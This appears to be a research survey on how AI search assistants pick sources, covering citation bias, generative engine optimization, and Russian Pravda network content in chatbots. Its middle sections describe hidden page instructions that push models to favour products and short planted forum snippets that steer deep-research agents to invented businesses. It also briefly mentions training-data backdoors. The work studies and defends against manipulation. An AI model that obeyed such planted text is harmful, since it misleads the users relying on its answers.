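Well-known brands differ from unknown ones in many ways besides the model's memory of them, so the researchers also ran a controlled test. They gave the models factual profiles of five products, with the brand names either hidden or shown, and asked for a ranking. For ChatGPT's model, showing the names changed which products reached the top three about twice as much as repeating the prompt did. For Gemini's model, the effect was about three times as large as that of repeating the prompt. With the names shown, ChatGPT's model placed the cable company Spectrum in the top three less often, by 33 percentage points, and Google Fiber more often, by 12 points.

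A name can be useful information, since a cable company may be a poor choice for someone who wants fibre. In another version, the prompt stated that the names were random and meant nothing, but ChatGPT's model still put the same profile in its top three 80 percent of the time under one name and 39 percent under another.

Lesser-known companies depend more on search. The model behind ChatGPT rarely named the business software companies from memory, and it added a brand to only 3 percent of its searches in that market. If an answer cited an independent page that named one of these companies, the odds that the answer also named the company were about 40 times as high, compared with about four times for the large internet providers. The parents' association is probably in the same position as the software companies, while a national party is more like the internet providers. But these tests used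 products, and the name of a party or campaign group could have a larger or smaller effect.

### News and political questions

Most of this evidence comes from shopping questions, for which a company's own site is an obvious source. Political questions often have no such source, so the choice among news outlets matters more. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, studied 366,087 citations from real conversations with 12 models in the spring of 2025. Of these, 9 percent went to news sites and 10 percent to social media. The table covers only the news citations.

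| Company | Share of the 20 most-cited outlets | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 67.3% | 14.5% | 0.3% |
| Google | 31.9% | 26.3% | 0.8% |
| Perplexity | 28.5% | 23.6% | 1.2% |

Reuters and the Associated Press together received 35 percent of OpenAI's news citations. Citations for product questions can be just as concentrated. Search Engine Land reports a study by the marketing consultant Kevin Indig in which 30 sites received 67 percent of ChatGPT's citations for product comparisons.

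Most of the cited news outlets were centrist, but Yang finds a strong liberal bias because left-leaning outlets greatly outnumbered right-leaning ones. The classification depends on whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared an outlet's articles on Twitter, not on what the articles said. Yang also could not see which pages the searches returned, so the imbalance might already have been in the search results before the models chose from them.

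Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, separated the two steps by giving six recent models the same search results. For each of five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, the models received three articles each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, plus one article that promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory. Hagar took the first three articles each answer cited, subtracted the number of left-leaning articles from the number of right-leaning ones, and divided by the number cited. All six models leaned left, with scores from −0.10 for Claude Fable 5.1 to −0.36 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

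So the lean does not come only from what the search returns, but it may partly reflect how well the articles answered the questions. Hagar took most of the articles from the citations of real AI systems but had to find some of the right-leaning ones elsewhere, and those may have been less relevant. With only five questions, a few weak articles could affect the result a lot.

The models also differed in how many of the ten articles they cited, with the Claude models citing about seven and the GPT models about three. Citing more sources gives smaller publishers a better chance of being cited, but it also lets in worse material. The GPT models never cited the article with the false claim. Claude Opus 5.5 cited it in 24 percent of its answers, though those answers did not necessarily endorse the claim.

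Many assistants store notes about their users, and these notes can also change which sources the assistants cite. When Hagar added a note that the user liked to read a particular publisher, that publisher appeared among the first three citations 33 to 39 percentage points more often. A note that the user distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election raised Opus 5.5's rate of citing the false-claim articles from 24 to 54 percent. A source can therefore be more prominent for one user than for another who asks the same question.

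The share of user-generated content also varies between assistants. In the Toronto data, Reddit accounted for 13.1 percent of Gemini's citations and 2.2 percent of ChatGPT's. Both figures are for questions about home internet and could be quite different for questions about childcare policy.

### When sources disagree

An assistant may cite pages on both sides of a dispute and still favour one side. In an early study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein gave models conflicting web pages on disputed questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. A page's relevance to the question strongly influenced the models' answers, while features that people tend to value, such as scientific references and a neutral tone, had little effect.

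Those models are now old, and later work suggests that a source's identity can matter too. Hagar cites experiments by Dai and colleagues (2025) in which a news publisher's identity affected how often models cited it, even when several outlets covered the same story. AirOps found that when a page's headings closely matched the question, ChatGPT cited 49 percent of government pages and 35 percent of others. It cited Wikipedia 59 percent of the time, although Wikipedia's pages usually ranked low in the search results. AirOps attributes this to the amount of information on those pages, but the model may also favour the name. In the Toronto test with product profiles, publishers' names had a much smaller effect than brand names.

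None of these newer studies measured which side an answer took when its sources disagreed. Miyazaki and Hall (2026) come closer in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, a study of voting advice. They gave five models the profiles of 36,300 invented voters during Japan's 2026 general election. If a voter opposed amending the constitution, the models became 37 to 98 percentage points more likely to recommend the Japanese Communist Party. Two other left-wing parties, Reiwa and the Social Democrats, also opposed amending it.

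Miyazaki and Hall attribute this to the pages available to the models. The Communist Party publishes its newspaper, *Akahata*, free on an open website, while major news outlets block AI crawlers. When Miyazaki and Hall asked models to classify web addresses, the models often labelled *Akahata* as independent journalism. GPT-5 Mini cited political parties' sites more than any other type of source in 42 percent of its answers, and the Communist Party's site was the main one.

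The differences between the models fit this explanation less well. The two versions of Grok showed the largest shifts towards the Communist Party, but they relied mostly on national newspapers. The models may also have learned more about the party in training than about its smaller rivals, much as ChatGPT did with the large internet providers. Researchers could test this by removing the party's site from the search results and asking for the same advice again.

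## Manipulating what an assistant finds

Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing or placing web content so that AI answers cite or repeat it. It ranges from harmless editing to deception. The parents' association could put a clear answer about childcare in its first paragraph, or pay an agency to post articles on popular sites. It could also invent testimonials from families, or hide instructions in the page for the model to recommend its policy.

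All of these techniques change the text that a model processes, so the technique alone does not show whether an edit is optimization or manipulation. Martinez (2026) proposes four tests in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies. An edit is legitimate if the facts stay true, readers can verify the evidence, the page contains no hidden commands, and the author discloses any commercial interest and treats competitors fairly. A paid article that hides the payment fails the last test even if every sentence in it is true.

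Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, define an attack by its malicious purpose, so a text can count as an attack even if its facts are unchanged. This definition is hard to apply because a page does not reveal its author's motives. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, sort nine common generative engine optimization (GEO) methods by what they do to the text. They classify five as manipulation because these methods fabricate or exaggerate, for example by inventing expert quotations, and the other four as legitimate changes of style.

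### The first GEO study and its retests

The best-known figure in the field is a gain in visibility of up to about 40 percent, from a paper that Aggarwal and colleagues first released in November 2023. According to Martinez, they gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each of 10,000 queries and rewrote one of the five pages in various ways. They then measured the page's share of the words in the answer, giving less weight to words that came later.

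| Edit | Page's share of the answer | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | |
| Added quotations | 27.2% | +41% |
| Added statistics | 25.2% | +31% |
| Added citations | 24.6% | +27% |
| Repeated keywords | 17.7% | −8% |

The researchers had already placed the page among the five that the model received, so the experiment could not show whether a search would return it. Marketers still often present the result as a promise of a higher rank in ChatGPT.

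Later tests of the same kinds of edit mostly found no significant benefit. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o mini cited a page earlier in its answer after an edit. It used about 1,900 questions and 16,000 documents, covering three kinds of product and three kinds of general question. Only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject led to a significant improvement, all of them for products. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, none did.

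Moving a page to the top of the model's input worked much better than editing it. For retail products, the move improved the page's citation rank by 2.77 on average, compared with 0.36 for the best edit. The benefit of an edit also shrank as more sellers adopted it, since one page can move up only if another moves down.

Puerto and colleagues also fixed the set of pages, so fixing it cannot explain why their results differ from the first study's. They attribute the difference to the measure, because a page can supply more of an answer's words without the model citing it earlier.

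To see what happens when a page also has to be found, *SAGEO Arena* (2026) added the search stage, using a collection of 171,003 documents. Martinez reports that optimizing only the main text of a page made it about 9 percent less likely to be among the top 20 search results and 6 percent less likely to be cited. The reason is clearer if we split the chance of a citation into its parts:

$$P(\text{cited})=P(\text{search})\times P(\text{returned}\mid\text{search})\times P(\text{cited}\mid\text{returned})$$

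Suppose the assistant always searches, and an edit to a page raises the chance that the assistant cites it, once the search engine has returned it, from 10 to 12 percent. But the edited page matches searches less well, so the chance that the search engine returns it falls from 50 to 40 percent. The overall chance of a citation then falls from 5 to 4.8 percent, although the edit would look like a success in an experiment that gives the assistant a fixed set of pages.

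Martinez found no technique in the 45 studies with a stable, lasting effect across platforms on whether searches return a page.

### Invented reviews and hidden instructions

Text tailored to a particular ranking can have a much larger effect than general advice. In *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of ten Amazon products and tried to promote the last one. Their software added an argument for the product or an invented customer review, asked the model for a ranking, and revised the text until the product rose. The best strategy put the product first in about 80 percent of cases, averaged over four models from different companies. Without the added text, the product almost never reached the top five.

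Yu and colleagues, including several members of the same team, repeated this with GPT-4o mini and at most five rounds of revision. Invented reviews put the target product first in 56 percent of cases, and arguments did so in 33 percent. They also tried the GEO methods from the first study, rewriting each product description once without feedback from the ranking. The product reached the top three for 7 to 9 percent of queries, little more than the 7.1 percent without any edit. Feedback from the model therefore seems to matter a great deal. As in the first GEO study, though, the researchers supplied the list of candidates.

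An attacker can also put instructions in a web page telling the model to favour a product. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) tested this attack on deployed search products in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*. In one test, the rate at which the assistant recommended a fictitious camera rose from 34.0 to 59.4 percent, according to Martinez. The same approach made a model up to 7.2 times as likely to choose one plugin, an add-on tool, over a comparable competitor. Once one seller used the attack, competing sellers had a reason to use it too, but all their products lost visibility as it spread.

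Martinez also describes an experiment by Pfrommer and colleagues (2024), who used hidden instructions to raise a product by about three places in a Perplexity model's answers. They gave the model the addresses of the pages, so this experiment also tested what happens after retrieval.

### A few words on a busy forum page

An attacker can add text to a page that searches already return instead of trying to get a new page found. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studies this in deep-research agents, which run many searches for one question and write a long report with sources.

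Researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and cancelling a Comcast subscription, to three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Google supplied the search results and GPT-4o mini wrote the reports. Between 17 and 23 percent of the retrieved pages were on sites with user-generated content, mostly Reddit. In at least 10 of the 11 topics, each system retrieved at least one user-generated page for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 different questions that compared products. An attacker who finds such a page does not need to guess how users will phrase their questions or what searches the system will run.

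The researchers used software to intercept the search results. Whenever the target page was among them, the software added text promoting an invented product or business, so nothing had to be posted online. In the main test, it added about 13 words to the page's search-result snippet, which is usually about 25 words long. In one example, Co-STORM then recommended a Mexican restaurant in Austin that does not exist. In a second test, the software added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, targeting three pages per topic instead of one.

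The attack has to succeed twice. The search must return the page, and the agent must then name the invented product in its report:

$$P(\text{mention})=P(\text{returned})\times P(\text{mention}\mid\text{returned})$$

| Test | System | Page returned | Mention if returned | Mention in all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snippet, one page | Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| Snippet, one page | STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
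| Snippet, one page | OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| Full threads, three pages | Co-STORM | 35.7% | 52.5% | 18.8% |
| Full threads, three pages | STORM | 75.6% | 40.6% | 30.7% |
| Full threads, three pages | OmniThink | 61.7% | 29.7% | 18.3% |

In the snippet test, 38 to 51 percent of reports mentioned the invented name when the search returned the page, and 22 to 37 percent did overall. The paper's abstract gives the first range as a share of the generated reports, without that condition. For full threads, the figures were 30 to 53 percent when the search returned a target page and 18 to 31 percent overall. Even the overall shares are large, given that the planted text made up less than 4 percent of what the agents retrieved.

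The snippet test, unlike the full-thread test, assumes that the search engine would pick the planted words for its snippet from a thread that may contain a thousand others. In both tests, the researchers chose their targets from pages that the same systems had already retrieved for the same questions, which helps the attacker. Putting the text at the end of a thread probably weakens the attack. The researchers did not test how long a planted comment would stay up before a moderator deleted it.

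Success also varied by topic. When the search returned the target page, the agents mentioned an invented roadside assistance service in 45 to 100 percent of reports, depending on the system, but an invented cryptocurrency in only 0 to 30 percent.

After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements recognized that people were already attempting such attacks there, and changed how they moderated it. Zhang and colleagues then tested 460 questions based on posts in forums of this kind. The search returned the altered snippet for 21.5 percent of the questions, and Co-STORM named a nonexistent compound in almost half of the resulting reports, or 10 percent of all reports.

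The researchers could not run the attack on OpenAI's or Google's deep-research products, whose searches run on the companies' own servers. The only alternative was to post false text on the live web, which the researchers considered unethical, so they counted citations instead. User-generated content supplied 12.1 percent of the citations from Google's agent and 0.4 percent of those from OpenAI's. OpenAI's agent may be less exposed to the attack, or it may use forum pages without citing them.

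### Tests on live products

For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), Liu, Hong and colleagues posted 27 articles on nine platforms, including Medium, YouTube and several Chinese sites. The articles covered an invented concept, an invented product and a matter of opinion, and contained distinctive phrases that the researchers could recognize in answers. For a week, the researchers asked ten AI search products about the three topics.

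| Topic | Products that cited an article | Later answers citing an article | Later answers with a planted phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

For each search product, the last two columns cover only answers from the day it first cited an article, and they leave out products that never did. Of all 1,004 answers, 17.5 percent cited an article and 7.5 percent contained a planted phrase. Products differed widely. For the invented concept, Grok cited an article in 94 percent of its later answers and ChatGPT in 35 percent.

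Where the researchers posted mattered more than how many posts they made. One article on a site that a search product often cited had more effect than 20 similar posts on a site it seldom cited. The researchers also put 40 posts on their own WordPress site, and none were cited within a week. Yet almost anyone can post on many of the often-cited sites. Of the 22 publishing platforms they tested, 15 had low or medium barriers both to opening an account and to posting.

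People already sell this service. Liu and colleagues paid a vendor $14 to promote another invented topic. The vendor published 13 posts within 28 minutes, and one AI search product cited one of them within an hour. This single purchase shows that such services can work, but not how often they do.

A journalist with only a personal website got AI assistants to repeat a false claim. *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (Germain, BBC, February 2026) describes a fake article, written in 20 minutes, that named Germain the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews repeated the claim within a day, while Claude did not.

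Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that hardly anyone searches for this subject, which makes it easy to dominate. Researchers call such a topic a data void because it has so few reliable pages that unreliable ones can fill the search results. The test shows that some assistants will repeat an unsupported claim from a single page, but it is weak evidence that one page could change their answers on a widely discussed subject such as childcare.

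*AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Risky sites, such as copies of real shops, appeared in 15 percent of Perplexity's answers, 8 percent of ChatGPT's and 4 percent of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57 percent recommended it and 9 percent warned against it. The sites' owners may have been trying to fool human shoppers and ordinary search engines, so the test does not measure how many were targeting chatbots.

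AI companies publish few details of how their search works, so it is hard to tell what they have changed in response to such findings. Martinez notes that the products Nestaas and colleagues studied have since evolved, so the study's success rates may no longer apply. A 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, which Li and colleagues cite, found that AI search engines filtered out traditional search spam but remained open to manipulation aimed at the model that writes the answer.

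### What this means for opinions

Nearly all of these experiments concern products and facts. An attacker promoting a camera only has to add its name to a list, but text promoting free childcare has to compete with many other pages on the subject, as it does in training data.

Puerto and colleagues included 142 debate questions, with text from websites on both sides. No edit to a page significantly improved its place among the model's citations. With GPT-4o mini, adding statistics moved a page down by 0.80 places, while putting the page first in the model's input moved it up by 1.54. Search rank may therefore matter for opinions as it does for products, but the study measured citation order, not which side the answer took.

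The live test by Liu and colleagues also suggests that opinions are harder to plant. Only 3 of the 85 later answers on the opinion topic contained a planted phrase. The researchers think existing discussion diluted the effect. But they tested only one opinion topic, and an answer can repeat a phrase without endorsing the opinion.

Attackers have opportunities to try to manipulate what an assistant finds. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Mochizuki and colleagues in which about 30 percent of the citations in AI answers to political queries went to user-generated content. To test directly whether such manipulation changes a model's stance, researchers could add arguments for one side to the search results on a contested policy, then measure the model's stance across many wordings of the question.

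### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to ignore sites where anyone can post. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight such sites in Co-STORM, it retrieved an average of 10.2 pages per question, down from 12.5. They conclude that blocking harms the system's reports, although measured quality fell only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale. They argue that the scale mostly reflects how well the model writes and misses the value of first-hand experience. An attacker could also use smaller forums that a fixed blocklist doesn't cover.

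Filters that look for odd text do not work against fluent writing. On average, the planted snippets were slightly more predictable to a language model than ordinary forum posts, so a filter that removed unpredictable text would tend to remove the genuine posts instead. Checking the finished report did not help either, because manipulated reports closely resembled those produced for the same questions without the attack. A language model could screen every retrieved page, but this would increase the number of model calls by 33 to 61 percent. Screening only user-generated pages would increase it by 7 to 11 percent.

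Li and colleagues trained a small ranking model to place original pages above versions rewritten with GEO methods. They also gave the assistant written guidance on judging sources, which another model had refined by comparing successful and failed defences. Across five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the share of answers that relied on the rewritten page fell from 50.3 to 6.2 percent. The models still used other pages almost as much as when no page had been rewritten. A fixed warning about manipulated sources was much less effective. With GPT-5.5, it lowered reliance on the rewritten page only from 45 to 36 percent, while use of honest pages fell from 90 to 72 percent of the normal level.

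Some of the original 50.3 percent probably did not come from manipulation, since a relevant page can support an answer without being rewritten. The rewritten pages also kept their facts, so the defence demotes true pages because of how they are written. Many of these pages might pass the four tests that Martinez proposes. Martinez warns that a strict filter could hurt small publishers who honestly describe what they offer. A lax filter, however, favours whoever can produce the most text.

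Yu and colleagues try to detect persuasion by having a language model score each page for appeals to authority, claims of popularity, false urgency, attacks on competitors and stories that lead the reader to a verdict. The method moves pages with high scores to the bottom of the ranking. It caught 90 percent of the tailored arguments and 96 percent of the invented reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of honest texts. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 12,000 of a million honest listings, though it gives a reason for each flag that the seller can contest. Paraphrasing every listing before ranking stopped a similar share of attacks but pushed 4.0 percent of honest items out of the top three, compared with 0.6 percent for the detector. TopCited.ai, a company affiliated with the research, already uses the method.

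The detector was less reliable on informational web pages than in shopping, catching only 50 percent of the arguments and 77 percent of the invented reviews. It caught under 3 percent of product descriptions with made-up statistics, because these do not look like persuasion. The honest texts in the test were product listings and informational passages, so the false-alarm rate for pages that openly campaign for something is unknown. Such a detector might demote the parents' association's page, which argues for free childcare, while letting through a neutral-sounding page with false figures.

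## State-linked campaigns aimed at chatbots

Most tests of manipulation so far were small experiments by researchers, marketers or journalists. A government can pay for far more text than any of them wrote, and researchers suspect that some governments now do so partly to influence chatbots. The most studied campaign is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites named after the Russian word for "truth".

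### What the Pravda network publishes

The Pravda network started in April 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024. *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the Finnish company CheckFirst, links the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea.

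By early 2025, the network had about 150 sites in dozens of languages. Some are named after Ukrainian cities, some target other countries, and others cover a theme such as NATO. According to ISD, a research institute that studies disinformation, the sites mainly republish posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels, along with articles from Russian state media. They do no reporting of their own.

The usual estimate of the network's output is 3.6 million articles a year. It comes from the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, which found an average of 20,273 articles every 48 hours in a sample of the sites. The group thinks the true number is higher because the sample left out some of the most active sites. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), a NewsGuard report, says these articles "are now incorporated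 in the outputs of Western AI systems". But the estimate covers only what the network publishes, and nobody has counted how many of the articles any AI system has retrieved or been trained on.

Few people visit the sites. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, according to figures NewsGuard cites, while RT, the Russian state broadcaster, had an estimated 14.4 million monthly visits to its website. The network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers, and its X accounts averaged 23.

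### Whether machines are the intended audience

The network publishes a great deal but has few readers, so the American Sunlight Project concludes in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) that it "appears to be set up to flood large-language models with pro-Kremlin content". The group calls this tactic *LLM grooming*. People now use the term both for planting text in training data and for planting it where a chatbot's search will find it.

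Other evidence fits this explanation. The sites carried no advertisements when NewsGuard (2024) profiled them, so they were not earning money from visitors that way. Viginum found that the operators optimize the pages for search engines. In January 2025, John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

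This evidence does not settle the question. The network spreads some of Dougan's stories, but NewsGuard gives no evidence that he runs it or speaks for its operators. He also has a reason to exaggerate, as people who run such campaigns often do to justify their budgets. Search optimization attracts human readers as well as chatbots, and low traffic may only mean that the sites failed to find an audience.

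The timing also suggests that the operators aimed the network at human readers, at least at first. They launched it seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers* shows that they added many country sites in April 2024, ahead of the European Parliament elections. Text published that spring could hardly have entered a new model's training data before the vote in June, though a chatbot could have found it by searching the web.

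People also come across the Pravda network's articles through Wikipedia, where DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to them. Influencing chatbots is a plausible aim of the network today, but no internal document or insider has confirmed it.

### Three audits with different results

Researchers can test whether chatbots repeat the network's claims without knowing what its operators intend. NewsGuard's audit found that chatbots did so in a third of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, found that they did so in 5 percent. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for ISD, instead measured how often chatbots cited Russian state sources of any kind.

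| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues | Maristany de las Casas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2025 | October 2025 | October 2025 |
| Questions | 15 false claims in 3 wordings | 13 questions | 5 topics in 3 wordings and 5 languages |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 | 300 |
| What the audit counted | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | Confirming the claim | Citing a source tied to the Russian state |
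| Result | 33.6% | 5% | 18% |
| Links to Pravda | In 12% of answers | In 8% of answers | 2 links in total |

The first two audits differ much less in how often chatbots linked to Pravda than in how often they gave false answers. In NewsGuard's audit, 151 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 answers linked to a Pravda article containing one. At least 95 of the false answers had no such link, although two of the ten chatbots never cite sources. In the Harvard study, 21 answers confirmed a false claim, and only four of them cited Pravda in support. The chatbots may have got many of the claims from the state media and influencers that Pravda copies.

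### How the questions affect the result

NewsGuard tested the chatbots on each claim with three kinds of prompt. An "innocent" prompt asked about the claim neutrally, a "leading" one assumed it was true and asked for details, and a "malign" one tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation, in some cases with instructions for getting around its safeguards. Writing a false story on request is a different fault from misleading someone who asked in good faith, but NewsGuard published only the combined figure. Rates of, say, 10, 30 and 60 percent for the three kinds of prompt would still average 33 percent, though someone asking a neutral question would get a false answer only one time in ten.

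In the ISD investigation, chatbots cited Russian state sources in 11 percent of answers to neutral questions, 18 percent of answers to biased questions and 24 percent of answers to "malicious" questions, which were worded as demands for material to support a fixed opinion. One malicious question was a request for details of how NATO and Ukraine are dragging out the war for profit. These figures concern citations, so they do not show how many answers were false.

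The subject of a question matters too. Alyukov and colleagues asked 13 questions, 32 times each. They adapted five from NewsGuard's report. Three more concerned broad claims that major news outlets had already debunked, and the last five closely matched obscure Pravda stories, such as one about biological laboratories in Armenia.

| Type of question | Answers | Answers with a Pravda link |
|---|---|---|
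| Adapted from NewsGuard | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Broad, widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| Matched to obscure Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (13%) |

An audit with only the broad questions would have found no links to Pravda at all.

Alyukov and colleagues criticize NewsGuard for not releasing its full list of prompts, without which nobody can repeat the audit exactly. They also accuse it of recording chatbots as having repeated claims that they had in fact flagged as disinformation. This second criticism is only partly fair. Under NewsGuard's published rules, an answer that identifies a claim as misinformation counts as a debunk, but one that repeats the claim and merely urges caution counts as a failure.

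Their own study also has weaknesses. Its 416 answers come from 13 questions, and three of the four chatbots gave nearly the same verdicts each time, so the repetition added little information. The averages also hide large differences between chatbots. Gemini gave about two thirds of the false answers. Almost all the Pravda links came from Copilot, and close to a third of Copilot's answers contained one.

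The researchers ran their test on April 22, 2025, almost seven weeks after NewsGuard published its report. That left time for debunks of NewsGuard's claims to spread and for companies to respond, which could account for some of the gap between the two audits.

### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute their results to data voids, which are topics with few reliable pages. Thousands of pages discuss whether childcare should be free. But if somebody invents a story that the chair of the parents' association stole the nursery fund, the only page about it may be that person's own, and a chatbot that searches for the story will find that page.

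This can mislead users only if they ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards fail. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if grooming worked, links to Pravda would also appear in answers to broad questions. Their results are good evidence that the network had not changed chatbots' general account of the war.

These findings are weaker evidence that the Pravda network does not exploit data voids. Every invented event starts as a data void, because nobody else has written about it yet. A network that copies thousands of posts a day will fill many of these voids even if its operators never look for them. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids, but they would expect such a campaign to focus on obscure topics, whereas Pravda republishes nearly everything.

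Sadeghi (2026), NewsGuard's lead author, has since restated the finding in *How disinformation reaches AI chatbots* without addressing this criticism. Sadeghi points out that three independent investigations documented the network. But Viginum and the American Sunlight Project, which ran the other two, mapped the websites and did not audit chatbots, so their work does not confirm the figure of one in three. Sadeghi now works for Alethea, which sells detection of such campaigns.

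An informal test suggests that the problem may fade once reliable pages appear. In an article for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), the researcher Alena Radina describes asking ChatGPT and Copilot two of NewsGuard's questions, one about the claim that Ukrainian fighters burned an effigy of Donald Trump and the other about the claim that President Zelensky banned Trump's social network. Both chatbots called the claims false and linked to fact-checkers. When NewsGuard tested ten chatbots earlier in the year, four repeated the effigy claim as fact and six repeated the claim about the ban.

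### Telling retrieval from training

None of these audits set out to separate what the chatbots found by searching from what they had learned in training. The difference matters because removing something from a model's weights is much harder than stopping a search tool from returning a site. Blocking sites also has limits, since NewsGuard warns that new Pravda domains keep appearing.

The simplest check is to ask the same questions with search turned off. If the false answers disappear, they came from retrieved pages. If they remain, training is a possible cause, but so is the model's tendency to go along with a question. Asked why Zelensky banned a social network, a model may invent a reason even if its training data never mentioned a ban. Auditors could measure this tendency by including equally plausible false claims that nobody has published. With search off, the effect of training is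 then roughly

$$P(\text{repeats a published claim})-P(\text{repeats an unpublished claim})$$

Suppose a chatbot repeats Pravda's claims 30 percent of the time with search and 12 percent without it. Suppose it also repeats the unpublished claims 10 percent of the time without search. Search would then account for 18 of the 30 percentage points and training on Pravda's claims for about 2. The remaining 10 would not come from Pravda.

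Dates provide a second check, because a model cannot have learned a claim that first appeared after its training data ended. One chatbot in NewsGuard's audit supported the story about the burned effigy with a Pravda article dated February 20, 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its results, so the chatbot must have found the article by searching. For claims that were circulating before the model's cutoff, dates alone cannot show whether a chatbot learned them in training or found them by searching.

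The third check is whether a base model can complete an article from memory. Waight and colleagues ran a similar test on commercial models, using Chinese state media. If the model reproduces a long and distinctive passage without access to search, the passage was almost certainly in its training data. Failure is much weaker evidence that the passage was absent, since models can recite only a small part of what they were trained on. A model that can recite an article may still give answers that contradict its claims when a user asks about them.

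### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

For *Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit from April 2026, DFRLab searched Common Crawl for material from several influence campaigns and then used the completion test. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab attributes the increase partly to the site's robots.txt file and sitemap, and suggests that the crawler had probably come to rank the domain higher. ISD found hundreds of web pages linking to the network, and these links could have contributed to the higher ranking.

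Common Crawl had hardly any of the Pravda network's English text until the end of 2024, so chatbots are unlikely to have learned the Pravda claims in the 2025 audits from training on it. AI companies also run their own crawlers, which may have collected the pages earlier.

Future models could be trained on more Pravda content, but 40,000 pages would be about 0.002 percent of one monthly crawl. If they passed the filters at Dolma 3's overall rate of 1.2 percent, about 480 would reach the corpus. The share that passes could be higher, because news articles in English are more likely to pass than the average page, or lower, because many Pravda articles are near copies of other pages.

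DFRLab says the pages will "almost certainly skew" future chatbot answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. It also cites the finding that 250 documents can create a backdoor in a model, but that result does not apply to opinions on subjects that many other documents cover. Any effect of training would probably be largest on the same obscure claims that cause problems in search.

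DFRLab ran its completion tests on the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta. Meta's training data for this model ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so the tests could not show whether models memorize Pravda text. The researchers tried material from older campaigns instead:

| Material | In Common Crawl | Completed by the model |
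|---|---|---|
| RT article on supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, January 2023 | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| "Reliable Russian News", a site in Russia's Doppelgänger campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| Articles on sites in Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms | Pages without their text | No |
| Press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, hosted on Glassbridge sites | Yes, with text | Yes, almost word for word |

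The RT article shows that state propaganda can get past a large developer's filters. DFRLab thinks the model memorized it because Common Crawl had archived it 17 times. But deduplication may have removed most of those copies, so reposts on other sites could have mattered more.

DFRLab concludes from the Doppelgänger case that pages in the archive do not necessarily end up in the training data. That is true, and Meta's filters may well have removed the Doppelgänger site. But the failed test cannot confirm that they did, because the model could have been trained on the pages without memorizing them.

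The Glassbridge sites load their articles through JavaScript, so the archived pages DFRLab checked had no article text. The press releases on the same sites don't depend on JavaScript. CGTN's release, about a documentary on the Iraq War, also went out through PR Newswire, a distribution service, and the model may have learned it from there. Ordinary press releases may get into training data more reliably than articles on a covert network of websites, because many sites copy them and crawlers can read them.

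### Filtering and fine-tuning

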